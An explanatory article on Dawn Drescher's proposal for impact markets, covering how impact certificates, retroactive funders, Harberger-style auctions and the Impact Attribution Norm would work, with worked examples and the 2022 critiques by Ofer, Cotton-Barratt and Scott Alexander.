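# Dawn Drescher's "Toward Impact Markets": impact certificates and paying for good work after it succeeds

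## What an impact certificate is and how the market would work

Foundations usually pay for charitable work before anyone has done it, so a grantmaker has to guess which projects will succeed. In a proposed impact market, investors would make that guess instead. The person or charity carrying out a project (the issuer) draws up an impact certificate, which is a contract that sets out what the project did or will do and who owns which share of the saleable credit. Investors buy shares early, and their money pays for the work. If the project turns out well, a foundation or donor, called a retroactive funder or retro funder, buys the shares at a higher price and the investors keep the difference. The blogger Scott Alexander likened this arrangement to venture capital for charity in *Impact Markets* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022).

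Dawn Drescher set out a long plan for a market in impact certificates in *Toward Impact Markets*, an essay published in March 2022 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with their money and time. Drescher worked on the project with Kenny Bambridge, Matt Brooks and Dony Christie, and kept revising the essay after publication, so the early draft and the later Forum version differ in places. The idea remains experimental. Manifund, a charity whose founders wanted to make impact markets happen, still favours it but concedes in a recent retrospective, *What happened to impact markets*, that small trials were hardly worth the complication.

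### Origins

The researcher Paul Christiano proposed impact certificates in *Certificates of impact* (2014). Anyone who does something good may declare themselves the owner of a matching certificate, and people who use the system treat owning the certificate as equivalent to doing the deed. Someone who would spend $100 to bring about a result should therefore be willing to spend $100 on its certificate, provided that the people who did the work issued it and that no other certificate covers the same work. The system changes nothing until people sell their certificates. Investors can then finance a malaria vaccine, receive the certificate in return, and resell it to a philanthropist who cares about malaria. Christiano argued that in equilibrium, the price of a kind of good deed should equal the marginal cost of producing it, because anyone who can do it for less will do it and sell the certificate.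 One drawback he noted is that deeds that cost almost nothing, including some that would have happened anyway, would sell for the same price, and the people who cared most about the cause would pay for them.

Christiano and Katja Grace tried the scheme in 2015. Their first round drew eight submissions, according to The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase first round results* (2015). They bought shares in two, paying $600 for half of a blog post by Ben Kuhn on donation matching and $400 for 3% of Oliver Habryka's work organising parties for the end of a Harry Potter fan novel. Kuhn's *Explaining impact purchases* (2015) told readers to count the post as only half as good a deed as before, since Christiano and Grace now owned the other half of its consequences. The buyers found it hard to value the work and even harder to divide the credit for it. They declined to evaluate a set of translations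 because they could not separate commissioning them from doing them, and they passed over some teaching partly because they could not separate it from other people's work on the same programme. They had planned to refuse collaborative projects unless the collaborators had agreed on shares, but found that they could not clearly tell which projects were collaborative. Christiano's *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015) reported that by December they had spent half of the $10,000 planned for the year.

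Drescher's essay presents the market as a variation on social impact bonds. In such a bond, investors pay for a social programme, and a government or other payer repays them with a profit if the programme meets targets fixed in the contract. Drescher wanted to drop the targets, arguing that retro funders usually cannot specify in advance which measurements would make them buy. Investors would instead have to read what the funders write, talk to them and work out what they value. This would let the market fund research and other work that is hard to measure, but every investment would be partly a bet on the funders' future judgement.

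A closer precedent came in July 2021 from Optimism, a project in the Ethereum blockchain's ecosystem, working with Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin. The EA Forum wiki's entry *Certificate of impact* describes a body called the Results Oracle, which rewards finished projects that it judges useful. It can pay the team directly, or it can use the money to guarantee a minimum price for a token tied to the project, so people can buy the token early as a bet on the Oracle's verdict. Buterin favoured paying afterwards because "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful" (quoted in OSO's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*). The resulting programme had paid out more than $100 million by the time of *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman et al., 2025).

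### Four layers

Drescher imagined the market as four additions to existing finance. Retroactive funding has to come first, because investors need a reason to expect that someone will buy their certificates. *Toward Impact Markets* calls for several well-qualified retroactive funders who watch the market closely, and suggests that some might exist to reward others for good purchases. Drescher expected these funders to save a great deal by paying after work succeeds, and sketched a shared prize pot for markets where responsible funders are scarce.

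The next layer is contracts, which are the certificates themselves. Founders, advisers, employees and early backers who want to gain from a project's success each negotiate a share, and a retro funder later asks for proof of that share. A certificate normally covers one bounded project, such as a conference or a single round of bednets, rather than a whole charity.

An auction platform then brings buyers and sellers together, because investors will hold back if they fear being stuck with shares for years. Impact stock and derivatives would follow much later. Drescher thought many investors would know too little about individual projects to choose between them and would rather back a team they trusted. To let them do that, a charity might issue stock where the law allows it, or outsiders might create a derivative that tracks the total market value of all the charity's certificates.

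### What makes a good certificate

Drescher and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt drafted rules for certificates that are meant to prevent the trouble Christiano and Grace had with shared credit. Certificates should be as clear and concrete as possible. The people who hold ordinary legal rights in whatever produced the impact should issue them together. Certificates should be consumable, meaning that an owner can take one off the market for good. They should also be incremental, meaning that they work without any change to existing financial markets. Drescher considered the first two rules crucial and was undecided about the other two.

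"Toward Impact Markets" uses a winery as its guiding metaphor. Employees, landowners, meteorologists and insects all contribute to the wine, but custom or contract makes the winery its owner. Bottling makes the wine easy to sell, and drinking it ends the trade. Similarly, an owner who "drinks" a certificate proves that it will never return to the market. This could reassure investors who worry about a glut, and could also let tax authorities treat the purchase as a donation from that point. The proposal is incremental for political reasons, since a scheme that asks for a financial revolution makes enemies and may seem unrealistic even to its supporters.

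Three sample certificates illustrate the rules. In the good one, Person A promises to publish a paper with Person B, within a stated year, that proves a stated result. A is selling half of the impact and B owns the other half. There is no funder outside the market, and neither person has a conflict of interest. Buyers know who owns the impact and when to expect the paper, and they can check that it exists. They don't know how much the result will matter, but investors can price that kind of uncertainty.

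The middling certificate comes from Eve, who will hand out 1,000 leaflets for the charity Vegan Outreach at Barbican Station in London between April and August 2022. Vegan Outreach has waived its claim. Eve will sell 90% of the impact and reserve 10% for any new vegans who want credit for changing their own habits. The work is concrete, but the ownership of its impact is unclear, because some of the converts may start leafleting and sell their own certificates, and no law or custom settles where Eve's impact ends and theirs begins. The reserve helps only if the certificate is very valuable. If the whole certificate were worth $1,000, for example, all the converts together would share $100.

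Drescher's example of a bad certificate reads, in full, "I, Hancock, will use my superpowers to do something for animal rights." An investor cannot price this without knowing whether it means a campaign against a large company or a stack of leaflets. The wording also allows for actions that cause serious harm, which would count against the certificate under the Impact Attribution Norm, Drescher's rule for valuing certificates (called "Attributed Impact" in the early draft). Drescher had a similar but milder objection to certificates for an entire active organisation or a living person's whole life, since nobody can foresee what either will do over the coming decades.

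Replying to critics on the EA Forum in 2022, Drescher narrowed the range of suitable projects. A suitable project has an owner whom market participants can agree on, through something like copyright, as well as a beginning, an end and a result that people can verify. A particular version of an article, paper or book fits well, but founding an organisation does not. Work that takes effect by changing other people's behaviour also fits badly, which seems to exclude Eve's leaflets.

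The rules therefore protect buyers partly by limiting what they can buy. Drescher acknowledged that charities with countable outputs would find it easier to raise money than charities that build a community or help people change their plans, and that issuers might chase whatever measure sells. Certificates could also discourage informal help. If a paper's certificate pays only its authors, reviewers and friends who talked through the argument may decide to save their ideas for their own papers. Written contracts can cover coauthors and employees, but not everyone whose conversation improved the work, and Drescher conceded that the joint-issue rule falls short there.

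### Selling the same work twice

Vague certificates also make fraud easier. Someone could sell the impact of "a fundraiser for Rethink Priorities", a research organisation, and later sell the impact of "a fundraiser at a vertical farming expo", when both were the same event. Even honest sellers' certificates can overlap, and buyers who cannot tell who owns the overlapping part will bid less for the whole of each certificate.

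Drescher hoped that independent firms would emerge to deal with this. Aggregators would compile every certificate from every market to expose duplicates. Auditors would examine each project at least twice. Before the issuer raises money, an auditor would check that the argument for the project's impact makes sense, that the certificate is concrete enough to audit, and that nobody has already sold the same work. After the project ends, an auditor would confirm that it happened, which for an article may only require following a link.

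An auditor can't prove that a certificate has no duplicate. But if all auditors publish their audits and check one another's lists, a second certificate for the same work should struggle to get an audit, and buyers would take the missing audit as a warning. A well-disguised duplicate could still pass. *Toward Impact Markets* describes the plans for auditors as inchoate, and they leave much undecided, including who pays the auditors.

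### One certificate from issue to sale

Drescher used an imaginary bednet distribution by the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) and its former partner Concern Universal to show how the parts work together. Neither charity had taken part in the planning, and Drescher did not want charities without financial expertise to join so early.

AMF first checks that some retro funder still wants more net distributions. Its staff then decide how to split the credit among themselves, AMF as a legal entity, and its partners, advisers and funders, though later negotiations may change the split. For the auction, they set AMF's cut of each resale and the minimum increase between bids. AMF then writes the certificate.

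In the example, Concern Universal negotiates and receives its share of the certificate. It has its own source of early funding, so it doesn't need an investor. AMF does, and a venture capital firm agrees to pay for the distribution in return for another share. A year later, the nets have reached their recipients. A retro funder notices the success and buys some or all of each holder's share. AMF has no further work to do. Drescher concluded that certificates "are not magic" and need no deeper meaning than any other contract.

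The example shows how the market works, but it is a weaker argument for using one. In the Forum version, though not in the early draft, Drescher adds that impact markets are probably unsuitable for investments as safe as AMF's. When nearly everyone expects a project to succeed, an investor can hardly claim to know better than the crowd, and a retro funder has little reason to pay a large premium for the result. Drescher had in mind individuals and young charities without a track record. They suit hits-based funding, in which a donor backs many projects that will probably fail in the hope of a few large successes.

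### Two ways to run the auction

The AMF example assumes that issuers take a cut of resales, which they do in only one of the two auction designs Drescher considered. In an ordinary share market, several people own pieces of a certificate and sell when they choose. A founder can give shares to employees and partners, raise money in several rounds, accept small investors, and keep a stake until the project has proved successful. But an issuer who sells too early misses most of the gain.

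The alternative adapts the Harberger tax, under which owners state a price for their property, pay tax on that price and must sell to anyone who offers it. In Drescher's version, the certificate always belongs to the highest bidder, and the current owner cannot refuse a sale. Each bid must beat the last by a minimum percentage, so the price can only rise, and the issuer automatically receives a share of the seller's profit. In the simplest form, one person owns the whole certificate at a time, so the issuer gets a single round of early funding, but fractional ownership is also possible.

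By Drescher's figures, an issuer might give up much of their income for the convenience of the Harberger-style auction. In the ordinary market, an issuer and collaborators might keep 10–30% of the impact until they sell out. In the Harberger-style auction, a large cut would discourage investors, and Drescher used as a benchmark the fees of about 0.05% that seem to work on cryptocurrency exchanges. Suppose a project starts with a value of $10,000 and a retro funder finally values it at $100,000. An ordinary issuer who sells 80% at the start and keeps 20% collects $8,000 and later $20,000. A Harberger-style issuer who sells everything at the start collects $10,000 plus a cut of each increase. Because the price never falls, the increases add up to $90,000 however often the certificate changes hands, so a 1% cut brings in $900 and a 0.05% cut brings in $45. The price isn't allowed to fall because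 the issuer would then collect on every recovery, and charities would profit from stirring up volatility.

A commenter under *Certificates of impact* had earlier proposed a harsher version, in which each new buyer refunds the previous owner and the creator receives the entire increase. The commenter argued that this would prevent speculative bubbles. Another replied that it would also leave outsiders no reason to look for promising work, since they could never profit from it. Drescher's version largely avoids this objection because the issuer takes only a small cut and the investor keeps the rest of the gain.

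A second objection from the same exchange still applies. Suppose a project has equal odds of turning out to be worth nothing or $2. Buyers might pay $1 now, but if the project proves worthless, the recorded price stays at $1, so cautious buyers may never bid that high. The defender answered that bad news would lower the prices of new certificates for similar work. That helps with bednets, which people distribute repeatedly, but much less with the unusual, one-off projects for which Drescher thought impact markets were most suitable.

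Drescher leaned towards the Harberger design with fractional ownership, reasoning that an issuer could turn it into an ordinary market by setting the cut to zero. In the auction the essay describes, however, the forced sales and the rising price would remain even with a zero cut, so the platform would have to switch those off separately.

### From blockchain to web app

The team's first prototype was a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, on a test version of the Ethereum network. It implemented the Harberger-style auction without fractional shares. Drescher liked the blockchain because transactions are fast, users can inspect the code instead of trusting the team, and its existing users understand unusual financial tools. Drescher also considers a simpler alternative, a shared spreadsheet in which buyer and seller each confirm a trade but handle payment elsewhere. An ordinary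 web service like this would be quicker to change because it needs no code audit. It would also shift many legal risks from the team to its users and suit people who had never used cryptocurrency.

At the time of *Toward Impact Markets*, the team had not decided which version to test first, but was fairly convinced that a blockchain would be "the culmination of our efforts one day". According to a note in the later Forum version, they chose the ordinary web and moved from the spreadsheet to a proper app. By mid-2022 Drescher was presenting that choice as a safeguard, since the team could hide or delete any certificate or shut down the whole site at any time. The team was not then building a decentralised market. Ofer, a critic on the forum, pointed out that none of the essay's reasons for preferring the web concerned safety, and asked whether the controllable version was only a stage on the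 way to a market that nobody could shut down.

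## Why funders would pay later and when investors would join

*Toward Impact Markets* begins its case for the market with four ways a retro funder could save, and estimates the size of each. A funder who waits until projects have finished doesn't pay for the failures, which Drescher counts as a saving of 5–10 times. The funder also no longer has to judge whether the team can do the work, only whether it was worth doing, and this halves the evaluation time. Paying later keeps the funder's money invested for longer, for a factor of 1.5. Finally, a funder with money it isn't ready to spend can hold certificates instead of ordinary stocks and bonds, so that the money does some good in the meantime. Drescher estimates this last saving at 1–20 times, with a question mark after the range.

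The first three savings multiply to a factor of 15–30, and the fourth could raise the total to 600. In a summary added to the Forum version, Drescher promises hits-based funders an improvement of "one or two orders of magnitude". That version also links to a separate estimate that impact markets may be 60–11,000 times as efficient as prospective funding, with a median of 500.

Drescher's team doubted this way of estimating. In a comment on a 2022 Forum post, *Retroactive funding impact quantification and maximization*, the team gave a sample estimate that multiplied gains such as ten times more seed funding and ten times better allocation. The team warned that such an estimate was much too likely to be an overestimate, because multiplying so many gains probably ignores many bottlenecks.

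Two of the four savings also look too large by the team's own account. The Forum version puts the gain from staying invested at 1.1 times per year over one or two years, or 1.21 at most. Reaching 1.5 would take more than four years. The saving from keeping money in certificates depends on the funder being able to sell them when it needs the money, but the team later wrote in *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally* that each certificate is "doomed to have very little liquidity". Most projects would need $10,000–100,000 to start, and even the most successful would almost never be worth more than $1–10 million in total, so a large foundation could not keep much of its endowment in certificates.

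### Who pays for the failures

The largest of the remaining savings comes from not paying for failures. Drescher's example is a funder who wants a conference to have taken place without too many attendees dying of Covid and with at least 90% positive feedback. Judging in advance whether a team will succeed takes the funder a day per proposal, and only one in five of the chosen proposals succeeds. Waiting therefore saves five days per successful conference. Drescher concludes that the funder could pay five times the price for each success and still be better off.

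Suppose each conference costs $10,000. Grants to five of them cost $50,000 and produce one success. Buying that success afterwards at five times its cost also takes $50,000. The funder saves five days' work and keeps the money for longer, but spends just as much. Investors who paid for all five conferences get their $50,000 back and earn nothing. They will want a higher price unless they can pick winners more often than one time in five or organize conferences for less. The funder therefore has to pay most of the 5–10x saving to investors to cover the failures.

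Paying later has a similar drawback, because someone else has to put up the money in the meantime. If the funder earns 10% by waiting a year, an investor who could have earned 10% elsewhere will want that much added to the price, so the delay creates a gain only when the funder has better uses for the money than the investor does.

Cheaper evaluation helps, but less than Drescher suggests. She reasons that if judging teams takes up half of all evaluation time, the funder can pay 2 × 5 = 10 times the price. But the two factors multiply only if evaluating a proposal costs as much as funding it. If a day's evaluation costs $500, five days add $2,500 to the $50,000, and the funder breaks even at 5.25 times the price. Evaluation matters much more for very small grants, where an expert's time can cost as much as the project.

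For larger projects, then, the gain has to come mainly from better selection. Drescher expects this because there are countless investors but only about half a dozen funders whom the team would trust, so a person with a good idea is more likely to know an investor. A funder who has never met the applicant can only assume the average success rate for such people, perhaps 10%, while an investor who knows the applicant may have grounds to estimate 20%. This is plausible, particularly for researchers who live far from the funders, but it is an assumption. In the 2022 comment, the team said it would like a way to compare investors' success rates with those of existing funders, since people might lose interest if nobody was consistently better.

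### The investor's condition

Drescher turned this reasoning into a formula in a follow-up post, *Chaining Retroactive Funders*. Suppose that backing one attempt at a project costs the funder a certain amount, including the grant, the time spent on checks and the risk to the funder's reputation. If the funder thinks one attempt in ten will succeed, each success costs ten times that amount, and this is the most the funder should pay for a finished one. The investor multiplies that price by their own estimate of the chance of success, then divides by their own cost. For the investment to be worthwhile, the result must beat what the money would have earned elsewhere:

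(funder's cost ÷ investor's cost) × (investor's probability ÷ funder's probability) > 1 + return available elsewhere

The left-hand side is the highest return the investor can expect, because it assumes that the funder pays the maximum and saves nothing. For the funder to benefit too, the investor's expected return has to be lower than this.

Drescher works through two cases in which a project takes a year and would cost either a funder or an investor $1 million. In the first, a charity that has succeeded in all ten of its past attempts is about to try again. In the second, the founder has no track record. The lowest prices the investor would accept, given below, assume that the investor could earn 30% elsewhere, the higher of Drescher's benchmarks.

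| | Proven charity | Untested founder |
|---|---|---|
| Funder's estimate of success | 99% | 10% |
| Investor's estimate of success | 99.5% | 20% |
| Most the funder would pay | $1.01 million | $10 million |
| Least the investor would accept | $1.31 million | $6.5 million |
| Highest expected profit for the investor | 0.5% | 100% |

The funder and an investor couldn't agree on a price for the proven charity, because the funder would pay about $10,000 to avoid the risk and even an investor content with a 10% return would want more than $100,000. For the untested founder, any price between $6.5 million and $10 million would suit both.

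The same goes for other safe projects. If the funder puts the chance of success at 90%, even an investor who is certain of it can expect a profit of only 11% at equal costs. If the funder puts it at 10%, an investor could be two or three times as confident. Lower costs can also raise an investor's return. If the grant is small and the investor already knows the project, the investor may be able to fund it for half of what the funder would spend, because the funder's checks take so much time. That doubles the return even when the two agree about the odds.

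The investor in the untested founder still has an 80% chance of losing everything. Someone who backed ten such independent projects would have about an 11% chance of seeing none succeed. Drescher accepts that these investors must be fairly indifferent to risk or spread their money widely. The formula also depends on the investor's own estimate of the odds. If the investor estimates a 20% chance of success and the true chance is 10%, a price of $6.5 million returns an average of 65 cents on the dollar. Overconfident investors would subsidise the charities for a while and then presumably leave.

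### Who keeps the surplus

Scott Alexander reached a similar result in *Impact Markets: The Annoying Details*, a July 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten. In his example, malaria projects cost $1 million each, and a quarter of them succeed and produce $5 million in benefits. A funder therefore spends $4 million for each success, while an investor who picks winners half the time spends only $2 million. Any price between $2 million and $4 million for a successful project leaves both better off.

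Alexander was more troubled by projects that everyone can see are good. If a $1 million project will obviously produce $5 million in benefits, the first people to buy its shares can resell them for almost five times what they paid without contributing anything. An auction would stop this, but the founders would then collect the surplus. Alexander reckoned that if founders generally kept half of their certificates, charitable projects would cost funders twice as much. He also mentioned an AI safety researcher on an ordinary six-figure salary whom foundations might consider worth $10 million a year. A successful impact market might force foundations to pay more than ten times as much for the same work.

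Drescher replied in the comments that funders would pay as little as they could. They would start with a prize slightly above the cost of an ordinary grant and raise it until projects appeared. If $200,000 a year isn't enough to bring another researcher into the field but $300,000 is, the funder would offer $300,000 and not mention the $10 million. Funders would keep making grants where the market offers them no advantage, as with projects that are sure to succeed.

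That is a good answer for obviously good projects, but Drescher's numbers for the riskier ones are harder to accept. In the reply, an ordinary funder gives 100 projects $10,000 each, and ten succeed. A retro funder instead pays $80,000 for each of ten successes and saves $200,000. If founders and investors split each payment equally, an investor who puts $10,000 into a successful project gets $40,000 back. The investor then has to be right a quarter of the time to break even, and about a third of the time to earn 30%. The ordinary funder is right a tenth of the time. Doubling that rate, as Drescher assumes elsewhere, would not be enough unless the founders took a smaller share. Drescher did call the numbers made up, but they illustrate how quickly a generous reward for founders uses up the investor's return.

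Secret bidding is also hard on investors, who have to guess the price years ahead. Once the work is done, they have already spent their money and have little bargaining power. Alexander pointed out that a funder should want to pay fairly to encourage future investors, but that the employee who sets the price may get credit for keeping costs down and no blame when investors stop investing.

### How long investors can wait

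A retro funder who waits longer learns more about a project, but the investor needs a larger payment for every year that passes. In *Chaining Retroactive Funders*, Drescher uses the example of a scientific paper to illustrate this tradeoff. After two or three years, it is fairly clear whether the paper is finished and whether anyone is reading it. Most of its impact becomes clear only after ten years, and experts stop revising their opinions after about fifteen.

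Drescher calculates that an investor who could earn 30% a year elsewhere can wait 8–9 years for payment. The calculation assumes that checking a project costs as much as funding it, and that the funder succeeds with one project in ten and the investor with one in five. If the average seed investment is *i*, each success costs the funder 20*i* and the investor 10*i*. The funder will pay up to 20*i* for a success, which leaves the investor a profit of 10*i*. Drescher then calculates how long money growing at 30% a year takes to increase tenfold, which is a little under nine years.

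This formula compares the profit on a success with a single seed investment, but the investor spent 10*i* to get that success. Getting 20*i* back doubles that money, just as in Drescher's example of the untested founder. At 30% a year, money doubles in about 2.6 years, so that is the correct break-even point on Drescher's assumptions. Even for an investor who knew the founders so well that checks cost nothing, the break-even point would be only about 5.3 years. The Substack and Forum copies of the post both print the mistaken formula without this correction.

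A retro funder who could wait nine years would see most of a paper's impact before paying, but one who can wait only 2.6 years will see that the paper exists and has found some readers, and will have to guess at the rest. A funder who pays after two years can save at most about 15% of the maximum price before the investor would do better elsewhere. After three years, no price suits both. An investor who expects to earn only 10% a year elsewhere could wait longer, about seven years.

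### Chains of later buyers

Investors also risk the buyer cutting its budget or changing its priorities. Alexander gave the example of a market that relies on one very large foundation. If a new chief executive funded only two-thirds as many projects, or the foundation dropped tropical diseases, investors in a malaria project would be hurt even if the project was going well. *Toward Impact Markets* asks retro funders to commit a firm budget and to give a few years' notice before they stop. Alexander preferred having many independent funders, but he doubted that funders within effective altruism were independent enough, because they share so many values and cooperate so closely.

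Drescher proposes a chain of buyers that would include people who don't have the money yet. Someone could make a binding promise that, if their business succeeds, they will spend some of the proceeds on certificates from retro funders they trust. The first retro funder could then buy early, expecting to resell. Investors and retro funders would differ only in degree, by how much risk they accept and how much they care about profit. Some buyers might come in even before the seed investors, by backing whatever a particular person does next.

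Drescher's main candidates for paying later are startups that depend on research. Companies trying to grow meat from cells, for example, need to learn how to produce it cheaply at scale, but they can't yet afford all the research. They could agree with an organisation such as Founders Pledge to spend a large part of the money from going public on buying the impact of that research. The promise costs them little if they fail, and they will have vastly more money if they succeed. In the meantime, it helps researchers raise funds and hire people. An investor who believes in the field but doesn't favour any one company could back the research instead of buying shares.

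But the promised price would have to be very high. Suppose a startup has a one in ten chance of going public in ten years. A holder who wants 30% a year would need a promise of nearly 140 times what they paid for the certificate. A holder who wants no interest would still need ten times. The chain therefore needs patient altruists in the middle, who buy certificates from investors after two or three years and hold them for the remaining time. Drescher's example sets the price too low even for a short wait. If one project in five fails between the first retro funder's purchase and the second's, Drescher suggests a resale price of 120% of the purchase price. The first funder would then recover only 96% of the money spent, and would need 125% to break even.

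### The shared pot

Where responsible retro funders are scarce or outspent, Drescher's shared pot would pay for projects that a jury of expert altruists judged successful. Certificate holders who want to sell to the pot must first pay into it, naming the certificate they are betting on. If the jury approves the project, the holders split a budget from the pot according to the value of each one's share multiplied by their contribution. If the jury rejects it, the contributions stay in the pot.

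The early draft of *Toward Impact Markets* includes full accounts for the imaginary bednet distribution by AMF and Concern Universal. They split the $1 million cost equally. One venture capital firm buys 30% of the certificate for $600,000 and immediately resells it to another for $660,000. The three remaining holders together pay $174,000 into a pot that already contains $10 million. After the nets have reached people, the pot spends a fifth of its money, about $2.03 million, on 77% of the certificate. Drescher reports the pot's spending as $1.86 million, which is that amount minus the holders' contributions.

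| | Cash at the start | Cash at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First venture firm | $1 million | $1.05 million |
| Second venture firm | $0 | $48,000 |
| Concern Universal | $500,000 | $478,000 |
| AMF | $0 | $781,000 |
| Pot | $10 million | $8.1 million |

The pot has paid $1.86 million for a distribution that cost $1 million, and AMF has most of the difference. AMF could spend it on more nets, so the money isn't wasted, but an ordinary grant would have been much cheaper. The second venture firm carried the investors' risk for the whole year, investing $734,000 and making $48,000, or about 6.5%. That is less than the 10% at the bottom of Drescher's range for what investors expect elsewhere. The firm also had unrealistic advantages, since Drescher assumed that the firm was certain the pot would buy, knew the budget and could see everyone else's contributions before making its own.

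Drescher admitted that it "took us a while to come up with a scenario that 'works'", meaning one in which the venture firms profit without an implausibly large pot or high bid. Drescher thought low profits might have an advantage, because a market that pays badly would at first attract mostly altruists, who are safer participants. But in a 2022 comment, the team described for-profit money as a big source of the expected benefit and noted that moving effective altruists' money around adds none. The pot could also give experienced investors a reason to lure in naive ones, whose losing bets would make it larger.

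In the Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander described another problem with offering a fixed sum of money. If investors buy $1 million of shares in projects competing for $1 million in prizes, they break even on average. If others then buy another $9 million of shares, the average investor gets back ten cents on the dollar, however good the projects are. A cap on total investment would prevent this, but if all the projects did very well, some would still earn less than they deserved. Drescher's pot has a similar problem. If it spent a fifth of its remaining money on each approved project and nobody refilled it, the eleventh project would get about a tenth as much as the first.

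Drescher answered that early investors can buy at lower prices, and that their expectations should depend far more on what they think the retro funder will value than on the total amount invested. That may be enough to persuade a confident individual to invest, but investors as a group still cannot get $10 million back from a $1 million prize pool.

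## Whether investors would profit from harmful projects

An investor in a certificate can lose only the money invested, but the harm a project does has no such limit. Drescher called this gap the distribution mismatch. A certificate is worth nothing whether its project ends in disaster or has no effect, so the investor has no financial reason to care which happens. Drescher compared the market to a first-aid quiz that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. Someone who ticks every box gets full marks, even though following all those answers would probably kill the patient.

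Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt centred their critique, *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022), on the risk that investors would profit from harmful projects. In the discussion below it, Ofer gave the example of a project that will probably do more harm than good but has a 10% chance of turning out well, in which case its certificate will sell for $1 million. The certificate is therefore worth $100,000 today. If the project costs $50,000, an investor can expect to double their money, whether the other 90% of outcomes are a waste of time or a catastrophe.

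Scott Alexander gives an example on Astral Codex Ten of a $1 million project that would rid Senegal of malaria, a benefit worth $5 million, but has a 25% chance of giving everyone cancer, a harm valued at $100 million. On average, the project leaves the world $20 million worse off. An amoral investor would still back it, because there is a 75% chance that it succeeds and a funder pays $5 million, for an average return of $3.75 million.

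The incentive is even stronger if the possible disaster is human extinction. Investors couldn't spend their money after extinction anyway, so a purely selfish investor may ignore that outcome when valuing a certificate. Suppose Ofer's project has a 50% chance of causing extinction, a 40% chance of ordinary failure and a 10% chance of success. If the investor survives, the chance of success is 20%, so the certificate seems to be worth $200,000 instead of $100,000. Some people might hold back for fear of making extinction more likely, but Drescher expected investors to reason that somebody else would buy if they didn't.

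A market can also pay people to work against each other. In one of Drescher's examples, one charity protects a predator species while another protects its prey by making the predators infertile. Each might sell its certificate at a good price, although their effects roughly cancel out. The charities could instead agree to protect a fruit-eating species, a moral trade that would leave each better off by its own standards, but nothing in the market rewards them for finding such a compromise. Drescher considered the distribution mismatch a special case of this failure, in which investors profit from some possible futures at the expense of others.

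Finally, people could make threats in order to sell their restraint. Someone might attack cryptocurrency markets regularly, skip a few attacks, and sell the impact of not attacking. Drescher had heard, but not checked, that some companies polluted more when the EU introduced carbon trading, so that later cuts would look larger. Such threats worried Drescher less than the other problems, because attackers can already blackmail funders without a market.

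### The Impact Attribution Norm

Drescher's main remedy is the Impact Attribution Norm, which tells retro funders what to count as impact. Version 0.3, in the later Forum text of the essay, says in plain words:

- Impact means the gains from moral trade that a set of actions achieves. Progress on one set of values earns nothing if it does equal damage to another.
- Buyers count the interests of every being the actions affect, whatever its species and wherever or whenever it lives, even if nobody represents it on the market.
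- An action can have positive value only if it looked robustly positive beforehand.
- Credit goes to the people responsible for the result, as law and custom usually understand responsibility.
- Buyers compare the result with what would ordinarily have happened. They disregard any baseline that the issuer merely asserts or could easily change.
- Issuers have to argue for the value of their own work.
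- When buyers must judge on behalf of others, they assume that those others favour noncausal decision theories and the Kalai bargaining solution.

The baseline rule deals with the threats. Someone who refrains from attacking cryptocurrency markets gets no credit, because most people never attack them. To change that baseline, the attacker would have to turn much of society into regular attackers.

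The last clause covers people who cannot negotiate, such as future generations. Noncausal decision theories allow them to cooperate without any contact, because each side can take the other's reasoning into account. A bargaining solution is a rule for choosing one compromise. Drescher expected the market to grow quickly and wanted a rule under which nobody loses when there is more to share. Kalai's rule has this property, unlike the better-known Nash solution, but its result depends on the units used to measure each side's gains. Drescher was unsure of the choice but thought that naming any rule was better than naming none.

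The third clause is meant to address the distribution mismatch. Drescher explains in the commentary that buyers should value a project at either its expected value before it started (ex ante) or its value in hindsight (ex post), whichever is lower. Ofer's project had a negative expected value at the start, so a funder who follows the norm pays nothing for it even if it turns out well. If every possible buyer follows the norm and judges correctly, the certificate's price falls from $100,000 to zero. Drescher compares this to a doctor who treats a mild headache with a drug that is 99% likely to kill the patient. The doctor has acted wrongly even if the patient survives and the headache goes away.

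Taking the lower value also penalizes good projects that are unlikely to succeed. In Drescher's financial example, an untested founder has a $1 million project that the funder gives a 10% chance of success. If success would be worth $30 million, the project is worth $3 million beforehand. The investor needed at least $6.5 million for a success, but a funder who applies the norm literally can't value the success at more than $3 million. Even using the investor's estimate of 20% would raise that limit only to $6 million. The clause itself requires only that the project looked positive beforehand, which would exclude harmful projects without capping the reward for good ones. But a project with barely positive prospects could then earn a very large reward for a lucky result. The essay doesn't settle this, and in 2022 Drescher told entrants to the team's forum contest that the ex ante value was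 a ceiling.

### Measures to support the norm

Drescher expected the norm to need other safeguards. Curators would screen certificates, issuers, investors and retro funders, and could restrict the market to a single topic so they needed expertise in only one field. Retro funders would speak up when they saw projects getting funded whose certificates they would never buy.

Issuers would also register certificates before starting work. Drescher imagined a swindler who builds useless machines in many places, waits for a hurricane to turn away from the coast, and then claims that the nearest machine diverted it. Registration would expose all the machines that did nothing. It would be less useful against Drescher's other swindler, who learns that a natural process is about to absorb carbon dioxide and switches on a useless machine just in time. That swindler could register in advance.

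The economist Philip Trammell suggested opening a prediction market for each registered certificate, where people would bet on the certificate's value under the norm. Years later, a retro funder could look up what traders had expected before anyone knew the result. Drescher also wanted the market to reward exposés. Someone who showed that a certificate was harmful or dishonest could sell a certificate for the exposé, and a retro funder who cared about the market's health would buy it.

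### The June 2022 critique

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that launching impact markets would do more harm than good, even though Cotton-Barratt had helped Drescher draft the rules for certificates and Drescher's essay had promised both critics 1% of its own impact. They saw very high potential in the markets if someone could find a reliable safeguard, but they doubted that the norm was one.

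One objection to the ex ante norm was that funders may prefer a simpler rule, such as "you should buy impact that you like". Simple rules spread more easily, and teams that want their market to grow have a motive to promote them. Drescher's team replied that the norm only states what most effective altruists already believe, that people should judge actions by their expected consequences, and that one sentence could convey it. But the team had just struggled to convey it in the announcement of its forum contest. Ofer had complained that the announcement mentioned the norm only under the heading "Other less important details", while its first example had a funder buying shares because he loved the outcome. Drescher explained that the team had shortened the announcement because few people engaged with its longer explanations.

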